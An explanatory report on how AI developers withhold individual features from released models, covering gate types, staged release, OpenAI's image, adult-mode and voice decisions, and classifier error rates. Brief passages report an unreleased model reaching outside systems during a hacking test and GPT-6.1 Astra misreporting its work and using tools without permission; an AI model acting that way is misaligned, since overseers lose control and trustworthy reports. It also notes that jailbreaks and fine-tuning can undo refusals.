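# Withholding individual features from released AI models as a safety measure

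## What it means to release a model with a feature withheld

Feature gating means releasing an AI model but withholding or restricting one of its abilities. For example, a company may sell a speech model that will not copy a caller's voice, or a chatbot that describes a photograph but will not name the person in it. The company usually does this because it judges that ability riskier than the others. The mechanism that withholds the ability is called a gate, and it can be a missing button, a permission check, a filter, or the model's tendency to refuse.

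ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, restricted its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, within three days of opening it to testers. The model makes short films with sound from a text description or an image. Pan Tianhong, who founded the Chinese tech outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face and got back audio that sounded almost like him, although he had supplied no recording, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). The operators of Jimeng, the app that offers the model in China, then stopped accepting lifelike photos or videos of people as reference material. ByteDance also began asking users of Jimeng and another of its apps to record their own face and voice before creating a digital avatar. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* describes a narrower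 block, on celebrity faces, with an identity check for people who want to appear in their own clips. In both accounts, users could still make videos with sound, but ByteDance limited which images of people they could use.

Neither outlet reports that ByteDance retrained Seedance, and three days is very little time to do it. The model could most likely still match Pan's voice to his face after the change. (It had also reproduced his office, which suggests that it had learned from his published videos rather than inferring his voice from his face.) Such an ability is a latent capability, which is something the trained model can do but its developer does not offer to users. The offered capability is what remains available to users after all the gates are applied.

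A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with "identical model weights", the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Fable is available to everyone, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available to vetted people and organisations, with some of those safeguards relaxed. The products therefore differ only in their safeguards and in who can use them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split in the November 2026 version.

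### Who holds the model

How hard a gate is to bypass depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provided the theory for the hosted arrangement. Structured access means a controlled, arm's-length interaction between the user and the AI system. It requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, and controls on modification and reproduction, which keep users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Use controls can be part of the software or the procedures around it. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose illness could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the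 model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis.

Shevlane argues for hosting on the grounds that software is both information and a tool. Publishing only some of the how-to information works badly, because users get either too little to run the system or enough to do whatever they like with it. Hosting avoids this problem because people can use the tool without having the file they would need to change it. The developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe, which is impossible once people have downloaded the file. An obvious objection is that hosting leaves these decisions with companies that have a commercial interest in them. Shevlane correctly replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, but this is not the usual arrangement.

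*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places hosted and downloadable models on a scale with six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and other components are also public. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but the developer has less control over their risks. The scale classifies whole systems, however, so two products at the same level can differ in many of their features.

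*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the feature level by separating availability, whether the developer has released a component, from access, whether people can actually use it. It divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Utility includes modality, meaning a kind of input or output such as text, images, audio or video. Of the four leading models the paper compares, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted images, while Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3 took only text and code. Resourcing can keep people out even when the developer imposes no restrictions. The processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B locally, for example, cost at least $200,000. That barrier is a poor safety measure because it falls as hardware and models improve and does not stop a rich attacker.

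### Where a gate can sit

The outermost place to withhold a feature is the product interface. The developer leaves out the button, the upload box or the microphone, so users have no way to request the feature. OpenAI launched GPT-4 this way, with text input only, although the model could also read images. The model keeps the capability, and the developer can restore access with a software update. Leaving out a feature stops honest and dishonest users alike, but an interface can also offer a narrow part of a risky ability. For example, Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, runs on Mythos 5.1. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, including those who could not get Mythos itself.

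Developers can use account and API permissions to give a feature to some users and withhold it from others, based on who they are or what they want it for. Google's Cloud Vision service could recognise the faces of a set list of celebrities, but Google limited which customers could use that function, as Shevlane describes. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 depended on purpose: extracting keywords from a passage was generally safe, spam was prohibited, and social media posts needed a case-by-case decision. Checking a user's identity or purpose before enabling a withheld feature is called vetted access. Permissions can also control tools, such as web browsing. The developer can reverse its decision for individual accounts, but the model must retain the capability because approved customers use it. Users can also share passwords or screens, which developers cannot fully monitor, as Solaiman notes,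 though the check is still some barrier to access.

A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs so that the system can block some of them. One may check the request before it reaches the main model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. Because classifiers work on content, they can block part of a feature and leave the rest. Jimeng's rule requires a similar check, since software or a person must decide whether an uploaded face looks real. The system can also send a blocked request to another model instead of returning an error message. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it automatically sent certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

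Someone has to choose what a classifier looks for and how easily it is triggered. Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, came with a filter that mainly caught sexual images and let through violence and gore. Solaiman calls this choice of what to filter a normative judgement. Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5.1 with a wide safety margin and accepts that they block some harmless work. A classifier leaves the model's latent capability intact. Only the developer can switch the classifier off on a hosted model, but users can often disable it on a downloaded one.

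With trained refusal, the model receives the full request and declines it. The developer teaches the model to decline certain requests after the main training, typically by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that this method steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the dangerous capability.

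Users can therefore sometimes get the capability back with a jailbreak, an input designed to make a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Fine-tuning can also undo a refusal, and that change lasts. Solaiman and colleagues warn that it can override safeguards even on closed-weight models whose developers let customers fine-tune them, and even when the customer means no harm. Anthropic tests a "helpful-only" version of its models, which has no safeguards, and can use it to measure capabilities that refusals block in the public version.

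A developer who publishes a model for download can leave out some of the weights or another component. Meta, for example, released its Chameleon model without image generation. Microsoft researchers had tried a cruder version of this approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs they considered often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. According to Shevlane, users could then either get no text or find replacement code online and have the full chatbot. Anyone who can supply the missing part can restore the feature, and the developer cannot withhold it again. How much of the ability remains in the released model depends on which part is missing. DialoGPT retained the full ability and lacked only the code to output text, whereas a component with its own learned weights would take training to replace.

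At the innermost gate, the developer leaves material out of the training data so that the model never learns the unwanted skill and no later check has to catch requests for it. This is the only gate here that, if it works, leaves no latent capability in the model. However, the developer then cannot offer the feature to vetted users without training the model further. People who hold the weights can do that training too, and Shevlane expects some of them to teach a model what its developer avoided. It is also hard to remove a dangerous skill without weakening useful ones. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, acknowledges that reducing biological risk without unduly harming biomedical ability takes more technical effort than a less targeted method.

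These gates control only the developer's own model. A blocked user may still get the same result from another product, another model or a combination of permitted features. This is called substitution, and it can make a gate pointless even when the gate is technically perfect.

### Whole models and general rules

A developer that withholds a feature releases the model but tries to remove one ability entirely without weakening the others. Google and DeepMind withheld whole models when they announced the image generator Imagen and the language model Gopher, respectively, without giving the public access to either. OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 was closer to withholding a feature. OpenAI published four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it believed the smaller ones were less open to misuse. But the smaller models were worse at most things, which is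 why Shevlane calls model size a very imprecise control.

General content rules also differ from withheld features because they remove no function from the product. A usage policy that forbids fraud, for example, applies to text, speech and images alike. The distinction is less clear when a rule covers a whole field of skill. A chatbot's refusal to help with a cyberattack looks like an ordinary content rule until the developer offers that help to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Hacking skill is then a feature that only some users have, and it makes sense to treat the restriction as a gate.

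### Restrictions added after release

Seedance got its gate after the public had found the problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote their framework for this situation, with catastrophic risks in mind, and they sort what a developer can do to a model already in use into five classes:

- restrictions on users, by blocking some or admitting only a list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
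- restrictions on capabilities or features, among them output filters, shorter memory, limits on autonomy and the loss of fine-tuning
- restrictions on use cases, which include bans on high-stakes applications and limits on tools
- shutdown, from withdrawal of the model to its destruction

Developers can combine these classes of restriction. In one of the paper's examples, outside auditors can still fine-tune a model while everyone else loses that ability. Jimeng's response combined a restriction on a feature with a check on users. The milder classes matter because developers have a reason to hesitate before a shutdown, since it can break products that customers have built on the model. Removing one function is easier to do early, when there is little evidence.

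All five work only while the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for such models. A developer can stop distributing the weights, but copies already downloaded keep working. Any lasting gate on an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the weights before release.

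### The six gates, from outside the model to inside

Developers often restrict one feature in several ways. Fable 5.1 combines trained refusals with classifiers around the model, and only users approved through a verification programme may use the more permissive version.

| Gate | What it acts on | What it stops | Who can reverse it | Does the latent capability remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product interface | The controls and uploads an app provides | Every request that needs the missing control | The developer, by an update | Yes, in full |
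| Account or API permission | The user's identity, purpose or plan | Requests from users without approval | The developer, account by account | Yes, and approved users have it |
| Input or output classifier | The content of requests and answers | Whatever the classifier flags, including some harmless work | The developer if hosted; often the user if downloaded | Yes, in full |
| Trained refusal | The model's own response to a request | Requests the model recognises as ones to decline | Anyone with a working jailbreak or the means to fine-tune | Yes, mostly |
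| Missing weights or component | The files the developer publishes | Functions that need the missing part | Anyone who can find or rebuild the part | Depends on the part |
| Training data left out | What the model learns | The skill itself, if the filtering works | Anyone who can train the model further | No, or only in traces |

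## How developers decide what to withhold and when to release it

Besides choosing a gate, the developer has to decide who gets the feature and what would have to change before everyone else gets it. Some of the evidence is technical, such as capability tests and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. A pilot adds evidence from real users, as when Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, tested GPT-4's ability to read images. Developers also consider factors that have little to do with the model itself, such as lawsuits, regulation, expected demand, what rivals already offer, and whether they have enough processors to run the feature.

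The *GPT-4o System Card* describes how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries. They worked on successive versions in four phases between early March and late June 2024, continuing after OpenAI released the text version in May. The *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the model's image generator, describes how OpenAI turned thousands of its testers' hostile conversations into automated tests. The company could then adjust a filter and check whether the old attacks still worked.

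### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's formal procedure comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that, under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject this advice, so the group has no veto, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The group applies the rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, which still requires someone to judge how much reduction is sufficient.

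This procedure formally takes rivals' releases into account. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". The change makes some sense because users can easily switch to another lab's model when one lab withholds a capability, but it also lets the least careful lab set the standard for the others.

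Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for the same kind of risk, with its own rules on governance and external review. The first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It also required the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework. It started the rewrite after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

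A company can revise its voluntary conditions whenever they become inconvenient, but not its legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that matches its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice.

Many withheld features never go through the procedures in developers' safety frameworks. Those frameworks cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, not a chatbot's ability to draw celebrities or write erotica. OpenAI noted that launching GPT-4o's image generator triggered no Preparedness tests beyond those it had already run on the model. Policy staff and executives seem to make the decisions about features like this one, and outsiders know much less about how they decide than about the frameworks.

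### GPT-4o's image output

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it withheld the model's image output. *Hello GPT-4o* (2024) included pictures the model had made, among them a robot typing a diary and then tearing up the page, but users who sent the model text and images got only text back. Speech came later and only in preset voices; OpenAI was already withholding Voice Engine, its voice-copying model. ChatGPT could still produce images through DALL·E 3, a separate model that worked from a prompt the chatbot had rewritten. GPT-4o's own image output could transform an uploaded photograph and follow much more detailed instructions than DALL·E 3 could.

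OpenAI explained the delay in one sentence, saying that over the following "weeks and months" it would work on the technical infrastructure, usability (through further training) and safety needed to release GPT-4o's other modalities. It did not say how much of the delay was due to each. The catastrophic-risk tests probably did not contribute to the delay, because GPT-4o had scored no higher than medium in any category, with or without safeguards, and OpenAI's rule at the time allowed release at medium.

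OpenAI released GPT-4o's image output on 25 March 2025, more than ten months after demonstrating it. Google's Gemini had offered the feature first, as the programmer Willison pointed out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*. OpenAI's own *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes the tool's abilities at length but doesn't explain the delay. The best clue is a comment about quality from Gabriel Goh, who led the research. He told Robison, in *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*, that legible text inside images had taken "many, many months to get right". Lambert's close technical reading of the launch, *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* (2025), found "no clear signs of why this took so long".

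OpenAI had already built safety checks into image generation by then. The chat model could refuse to start an image. If it went ahead, classifiers checked the request and could block it. After the model generated the image, more classifiers and a separate reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies checked it before the user saw it.

OpenAI also published test results for these layers. Against the outside testers' attacks, the filters alone let through a forbidden image 4.5% of the time and wrongly blocked 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's refusals cut the failures to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. On prompts meant to reflect real use across the risk categories, the full system failed 6.8% of the time and wrongly refused less than 1% of acceptable requests. OpenAI gave no pass mark with these figures, so readers can see the trade-off it faced but not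 why it considered this balance good enough, or whether the safeguards of six months earlier would have fallen short.

The policy on public figures became looser. OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E from producing any image of a public figure. GPT-4o could draw adult public figures from the first day unless they opted out, although OpenAI still tried to block violent, hateful and erotic images of them and photorealistic images of public figures who are minors. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the change in launch week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang argues that broad bans feel safest to the people who write them because nobody sees the good uses the bans prevent. An opt-out list also spares OpenAI's staff from deciding who is important enough to protect. Jang credits "more precise technical levers" with making the permissive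 policy possible.

That account is plausible, because finer filters take time to build and a company that has them can adopt a narrower rule. However, The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that competitors such as xAI were imposing fewer limits on images, which may have put pressure on OpenAI to do the same. Either explanation would lead to the same policy, and Jang's essay doesn't show which is right, because a company under competitive pressure would have good reason to publish the same arguments.

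Computing capacity is another possible reason for the delay. OpenAI had included free users in the launch, but one day later its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed their access because the tool was more popular than expected, as Roth reported for The Verge. At one point the generator brought in a million new users in under an hour. OpenAI slowed the release of other features and borrowed processors from its research division, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*. OpenAI openly gave capacity as its reason for making free users wait in March 2025, and capacity may also have been a constraint the previous autumn. Outsiders can't separate its effect from those of safety and quality, because there is no public information on when the safeguards were ready, when the pictures were good enough or how many processors were free.

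### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI also planned to divide an adult mode by modality. Altman announced on X in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and OpenAI scheduled the release first for December and then for the first quarter of 2026. The mode would have allowed erotica in text chats but not erotic images, voice or video.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's planned adult mode would be limited to text. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* both rely on the Journal's story, so they do not confirm it independently, but an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the story and described the planned feature as smut rather than pornography. Limiting the feature to text makes sense as a safety measure because explicit pictures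 can show real people. In 2025, xAI drew worldwide condemnation after people used its chatbot Grok to fabricate sexual images of real people, including children.

OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed even the text version in January 2026, but the company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead. The council feared emotional dependence and expected minors to get round the age check. The check predicted age from behaviour, and at times it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate could have let in around 12 million of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a figure of about 10%, but for users misclassified in either direction.

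OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers also found it hard to reverse this training for legal material alone. When they trained the models on data that included sexual content, the results included scenarios involving incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

OpenAI's public explanation for delaying ChatGPT's adult mode changed during March. Early in the month, a spokesperson said that engineers were working on "higher priority" updates and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI now wanted long-term research into explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report,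 describes the decision as part of a wider effort to drop side projects. Some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The company also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just told investors that these were among the main risks to its business.

In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied, according to the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). In August, OpenAI began using age detection for another purpose, moving every user it identifies as under 18 into a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Failing to identify a teenager does less harm here than it would in adult mode, because the teenager gets the ordinary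 ChatGPT instead of erotica.

### The argument over staged release

The argument for releasing features in steps is that tests before release miss problems. A developer that first opens a feature to a few people can find those problems while the damage is small, fix them and then widen access. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, ties it to the company's belief that powerful AI will arrive gradually rather than in one leap.

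Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of that post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way" (Fortune, March 2025). They disagree about whether OpenAI's cautious, staged release of GPT-2 reflected its old belief that AI would advance in sudden leaps or was an early example of iterative deployment.

Recent evidence supports staged release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks, which the company had opened to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in ways that none of the existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole task histories and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. The account is OpenAI's own and supports a method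 the company already favoured, but a company has little reason to invent an admission that its tests had missed these failures.

The sceptical case appears in *Staged release*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. New models are rarely much better than what people can already use, so there is seldom a large jump for staging to smooth out. If a developer tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities, left a safety margin, resisted jailbreaks and monitored for misuse, staging would add almost nothing. The essay concedes that no lab seemed to do all of this very well. It also expects staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse, and for frontier models it tentatively suggests withholding fine-tuning and powerful scaffolding at first. (Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks. Users can build their own, so a developer can only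 partly withhold it.)

The sceptic is right about a model that draws slightly better pictures than the last one. For hacking, the essay's own exception now seems to apply, since eWeek reported OpenAI's models reaching the "critical" threshold in August 2026. The model's general ability can also be a misleading measure of the jump, because a new kind of output can be a large step even when the model is no cleverer than before. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image output, people had already been using the model for ten months, and OpenAI saw no need to repeat its catastrophic-risk tests. But the feature let users alter photographs of real people, and millions took it up.

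If a developer means to publish the weights as well, that step has to come last, since it cannot be undone.

### Conditions for lifting a gate, and the reasons behind them

Nobody seems to have counted how often developers publish a condition for releasing a withheld feature. OpenAI has tended to name a subject it will study without saying what result would decide whether it releases the feature.

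| Withheld feature | Gate | Who could use it | What OpenAI said would come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's image output, May 2024 | No image output in the product | Nobody outside testing | Work on infrastructure, usability and safety |
| Edits to photorealistic images of children, March 2025 | Classifier on uploads | Nobody | An evaluation of whether edits can be safe |
| Images in the style of a living artist, March 2025 | Refusal | Nobody | Learning how creative people use the tool |
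| Erotic chats, March 2026 | Refusal, with an age check planned | Nobody yet; verified adults under the plan | Long-term research into effects on users |

Nobody outside the company could tell when any of these conditions had been met. A developer may not know in advance what result would be enough, which is a fair excuse for the research on emotional attachment but a weaker one for the photographs of children. OpenAI had already tested its classifier on almost 4,000 images and found that it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, though it also flagged some adults. With those figures, the company could also name the rate of harmful edits it would tolerate. OpenAI did publish a checkable rule for catastrophic risk in 2024, when it said it would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and it published GPT-4o's scores alongside the rule.

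If a company doesn't publish its condition for releasing a feature, it can cite safety when the real reason is that the feature is unfinished, expensive or bad for business. It is reasonable to suspect companies of this, but these cases do not prove it. OpenAI never claimed that safety was the only reason for delaying GPT-4o's images. If it disguised its reasons for withholding adult mode, it at first did the opposite: its spokesperson cited priorities when the age check was failing and the company's own advisers had objected. A company can use a commercial reason to hide a safety problem, perhaps because the commercial reason is less embarrassing and less useful to people who are suing.

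Safety concerns and shortages of computing power sometimes coincide. In September 2026 Altman raised the idea of a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, and at about the same time OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported both in a sceptically titled article, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI gave a separate reason for each, but a company short of computing power also gives up less by slowing down.

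A safety explanation is more convincing when it is specific and when the company gives something up by acting on it. Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). According to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the company said the model was not always honest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. This is much better evidence of a safety motive than a general promise to work on safety, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers do not want an agent that misreports its work and oversteps its instructions.

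## Limiting a speaking model to approved voices

OpenAI released GPT-4o's speech output months before its image output, but limited it to voices the company had chosen. The model could produce other voices, including the user's own.

### Why a speaking model can copy a voice

The first version of ChatGPT's voice feature could not copy a user's voice. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that it chained three models. One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and another model read the reply aloud. Only text passed between them, so the model that spoke never received the user's voice. But the chain was slow and could lose information.

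GPT-4o uses a single neural network to take in sound and produce sound directly. It answers in about a third of a second on average. The drawback is that the model predicts the next sound partly from the user's voice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a model that can copy a voice from 15 seconds of speech and the matching text. Voice Engine was trained on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make for a given text. The training covered many voices, accents and speaking styles, so the model needs no fine-tuning for a new speaker. To generate speech, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result sounds like that person saying the new words. GPT-4o works differently inside, but it also learned from audio, and all but very short conversations give it more than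 15 seconds of the user's voice.

During testing, GPT-4o sometimes copied a voice without being asked. In a clip OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI called such cases rare but gave no rate. It linked some of them to very short, often inaudible messages, which users tend to send when they cough or talk hands-free in a noisy car. In these cases, the model was probably generating the user's next turn instead of its own.

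OpenAI worried mainly that people would deliberately copy others' voices. Anyone who could give the model a recording of another person's voice could make it say anything in that voice, which would help with fraud and spreading false information. OpenAI could not simply remove the ability, because the model's ordinary speaking voice also depends on it.

### How GPT-4o's voice gate works

The restriction on voices starts with the system message, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. For spoken conversations, OpenAI's system message included a sample of the preset voice the model should use. OpenAI had created the preset voices with professional actors.

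OpenAI then trained the model to take its voice from that sample and not from the user. In all the audio used for training after the main run, the ideal answer was in the voice from the system message. This training left the model able to copy a voice, but OpenAI decides which one. ChatGPT also did not let users upload their own reference voice.

Because training did not stop every accidental imitation, OpenAI added a separate classifier that compares the voice in the model's audio with the chosen preset voice while the model is still talking. If the two don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. Even a switch to another approved voice counts as a mismatch. Checking during the answer keeps the conversation fast, but a user may hear the beginning of the wrong voice before the system cuts it off. OpenAI does not report how long the cutoff takes.

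OpenAI needed a new classifier because its existing filters read text. It could run them on a transcript of the conversation to catch violent or erotic language, but a transcript looks the same whoever is speaking. Music posed a similar problem, so OpenAI built filters to detect it and, in the first limited test of this voice mode, told the model not to sing at all. (Refusing to name a speaker from their voice is a separate restriction, which OpenAI taught through trained refusal.)

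### What the classifier's figures mean

In August 2024 OpenAI published the classifier's recall and precision over a conversation. Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its blocks that are correct.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The test included speech in OpenAI's other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and a range of human recordings. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. Perfect recall is more reassuring when the number of samples is large, but OpenAI did not publish that number. If a classifier catches all of 300 violations, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). The samples also came from OpenAI's own evaluations, and an attacker may find a case they did not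 cover.

The precision figure is easier to misread. When the system cuts someone off in a real conversation, it would be right 96% of the time only if violations were as common there as in the test. OpenAI did not say how common they were in either setting.

Suppose the test had 1,000 conversations with a violation and 1,000 normal ones. A recall of 1.0 means that the classifier blocked all 1,000 violations. If those made up 96% of its blocks, it also blocked about 42 normal conversations (1,000 ÷ 1,042 ≈ 0.96), which is a false-alarm rate of about 4.2%.

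If the same classifier runs in a service where one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation, it catches that violation and wrongly blocks about 42 of the 999 normal conversations. Only one of its roughly 43 blocks is correct, a precision of about 2%. The classifier is no worse than before, but violations are so rare in this service that even a small error rate on normal conversations produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

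The result depends heavily on the assumed make-up of the test:

| Assumed share of violations in the test | Normal conversations wrongly blocked | Precision at 1 violation per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | About 2% |
| 10% | 0.46% | About 18% |
| 1% | 0.04% | About 70% |

The 50% assumption is probably too pessimistic for the real product. It would mean that ChatGPT wrongly cut off one normal English conversation in 24, which users would hardly have put up with. OpenAI did acknowledge that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people were not speaking English, and described this as a problem of quality and usability. The published precision is only slightly lower for other languages (0.95, compared with 0.96 for English), but under the 50% assumption that difference means about a quarter more wrongful blocks. The figure for other languages combines roughly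 20 of the most widely spoken ones, so the result for one of them could be much worse.

Low precision may be acceptable here. A wrongful block interrupts a conversation that the user can restart, whereas a missed violation could make a real person seem to say something they never said. But a block shouldn't be treated as evidence of misuse, because at 2% precision nearly everyone the system cut off would have been in a normal conversation, and even the real violations could be accidents like the "No!" clip.

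These figures describe an older system. OpenAI made GPT-Live the default for ChatGPT's voice feature in July 2026 and will remove the earlier Advanced Voice option from the settings on 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026). Video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced Voice for now. GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time and has nine preset voices in ChatGPT.

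OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) doesn't give precision or recall for voice matching. It reports that testers attacked the model without the surrounding safeguards, at first before it had any safety training, and that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default". OpenAI therefore concentrated on other risks, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. The test results suggest that the newer model imitates people less readily in conversation, though OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the testers made. GPT-Live can still imitate people, because OpenAI now lets some customers give it a recording to copy.

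### From Voice Engine to custom voices

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and released a restricted version to the public long before announcing the model by name. It used the model for ChatGPT's voice feature in September 2023 and for a text-to-speech API that November. The API offered six voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor. Developers could have any text read aloud in these voices but could not supply a voice sample of their own.

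In late 2023 OpenAI began letting a small group of partners copy voices with its Voice Engine model, and it described the results in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, published on 29 March 2024. The video company HeyGen used the model to translate people's speech while keeping their voices. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute used it to recreate the voice a young patient had lost to a brain tumour, working from the audio of a video recorded for a school project. Partners had to obtain the original speaker's explicit, informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio so that it could trace each clip's origin, and monitored how partners used the model.

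OpenAI had been "all set" to release the model before concerns about misuse led it to delay, according to Speech Technology's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now*. In the March post, OpenAI said it thought any broad release should include both a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice and a "no-go voice list" that would detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. These conditions are much more concrete than the ones OpenAI gave for GPT-4o's images or for erotic chats, because an outsider can at least ask whether each safeguard exists.

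More than a year after the announcement, BGR noted that Voice Engine was still unreleased. In August 2025, OpenAI's Realtime API, which developers use to build spoken assistants, still offered only preset voices. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) says this restriction is meant to prevent impersonation.

OpenAI then opened the feature to more customers, but vetted them first. In December 2025, Salama's *Updates for developers building with voice* announced "broader access" to Custom Voices, limited to eligible customers "to ensure safe use". When GPT-Live reached developers in September 2026, OpenAI again referred those who wanted a custom voice to its sales team (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

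An eligible customer now has to provide two recordings. In the consent recording, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and agree to let OpenAI build a synthetic version of it. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script at all. The other recording is the sample to copy, which can last up to a minute. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings have different speakers.

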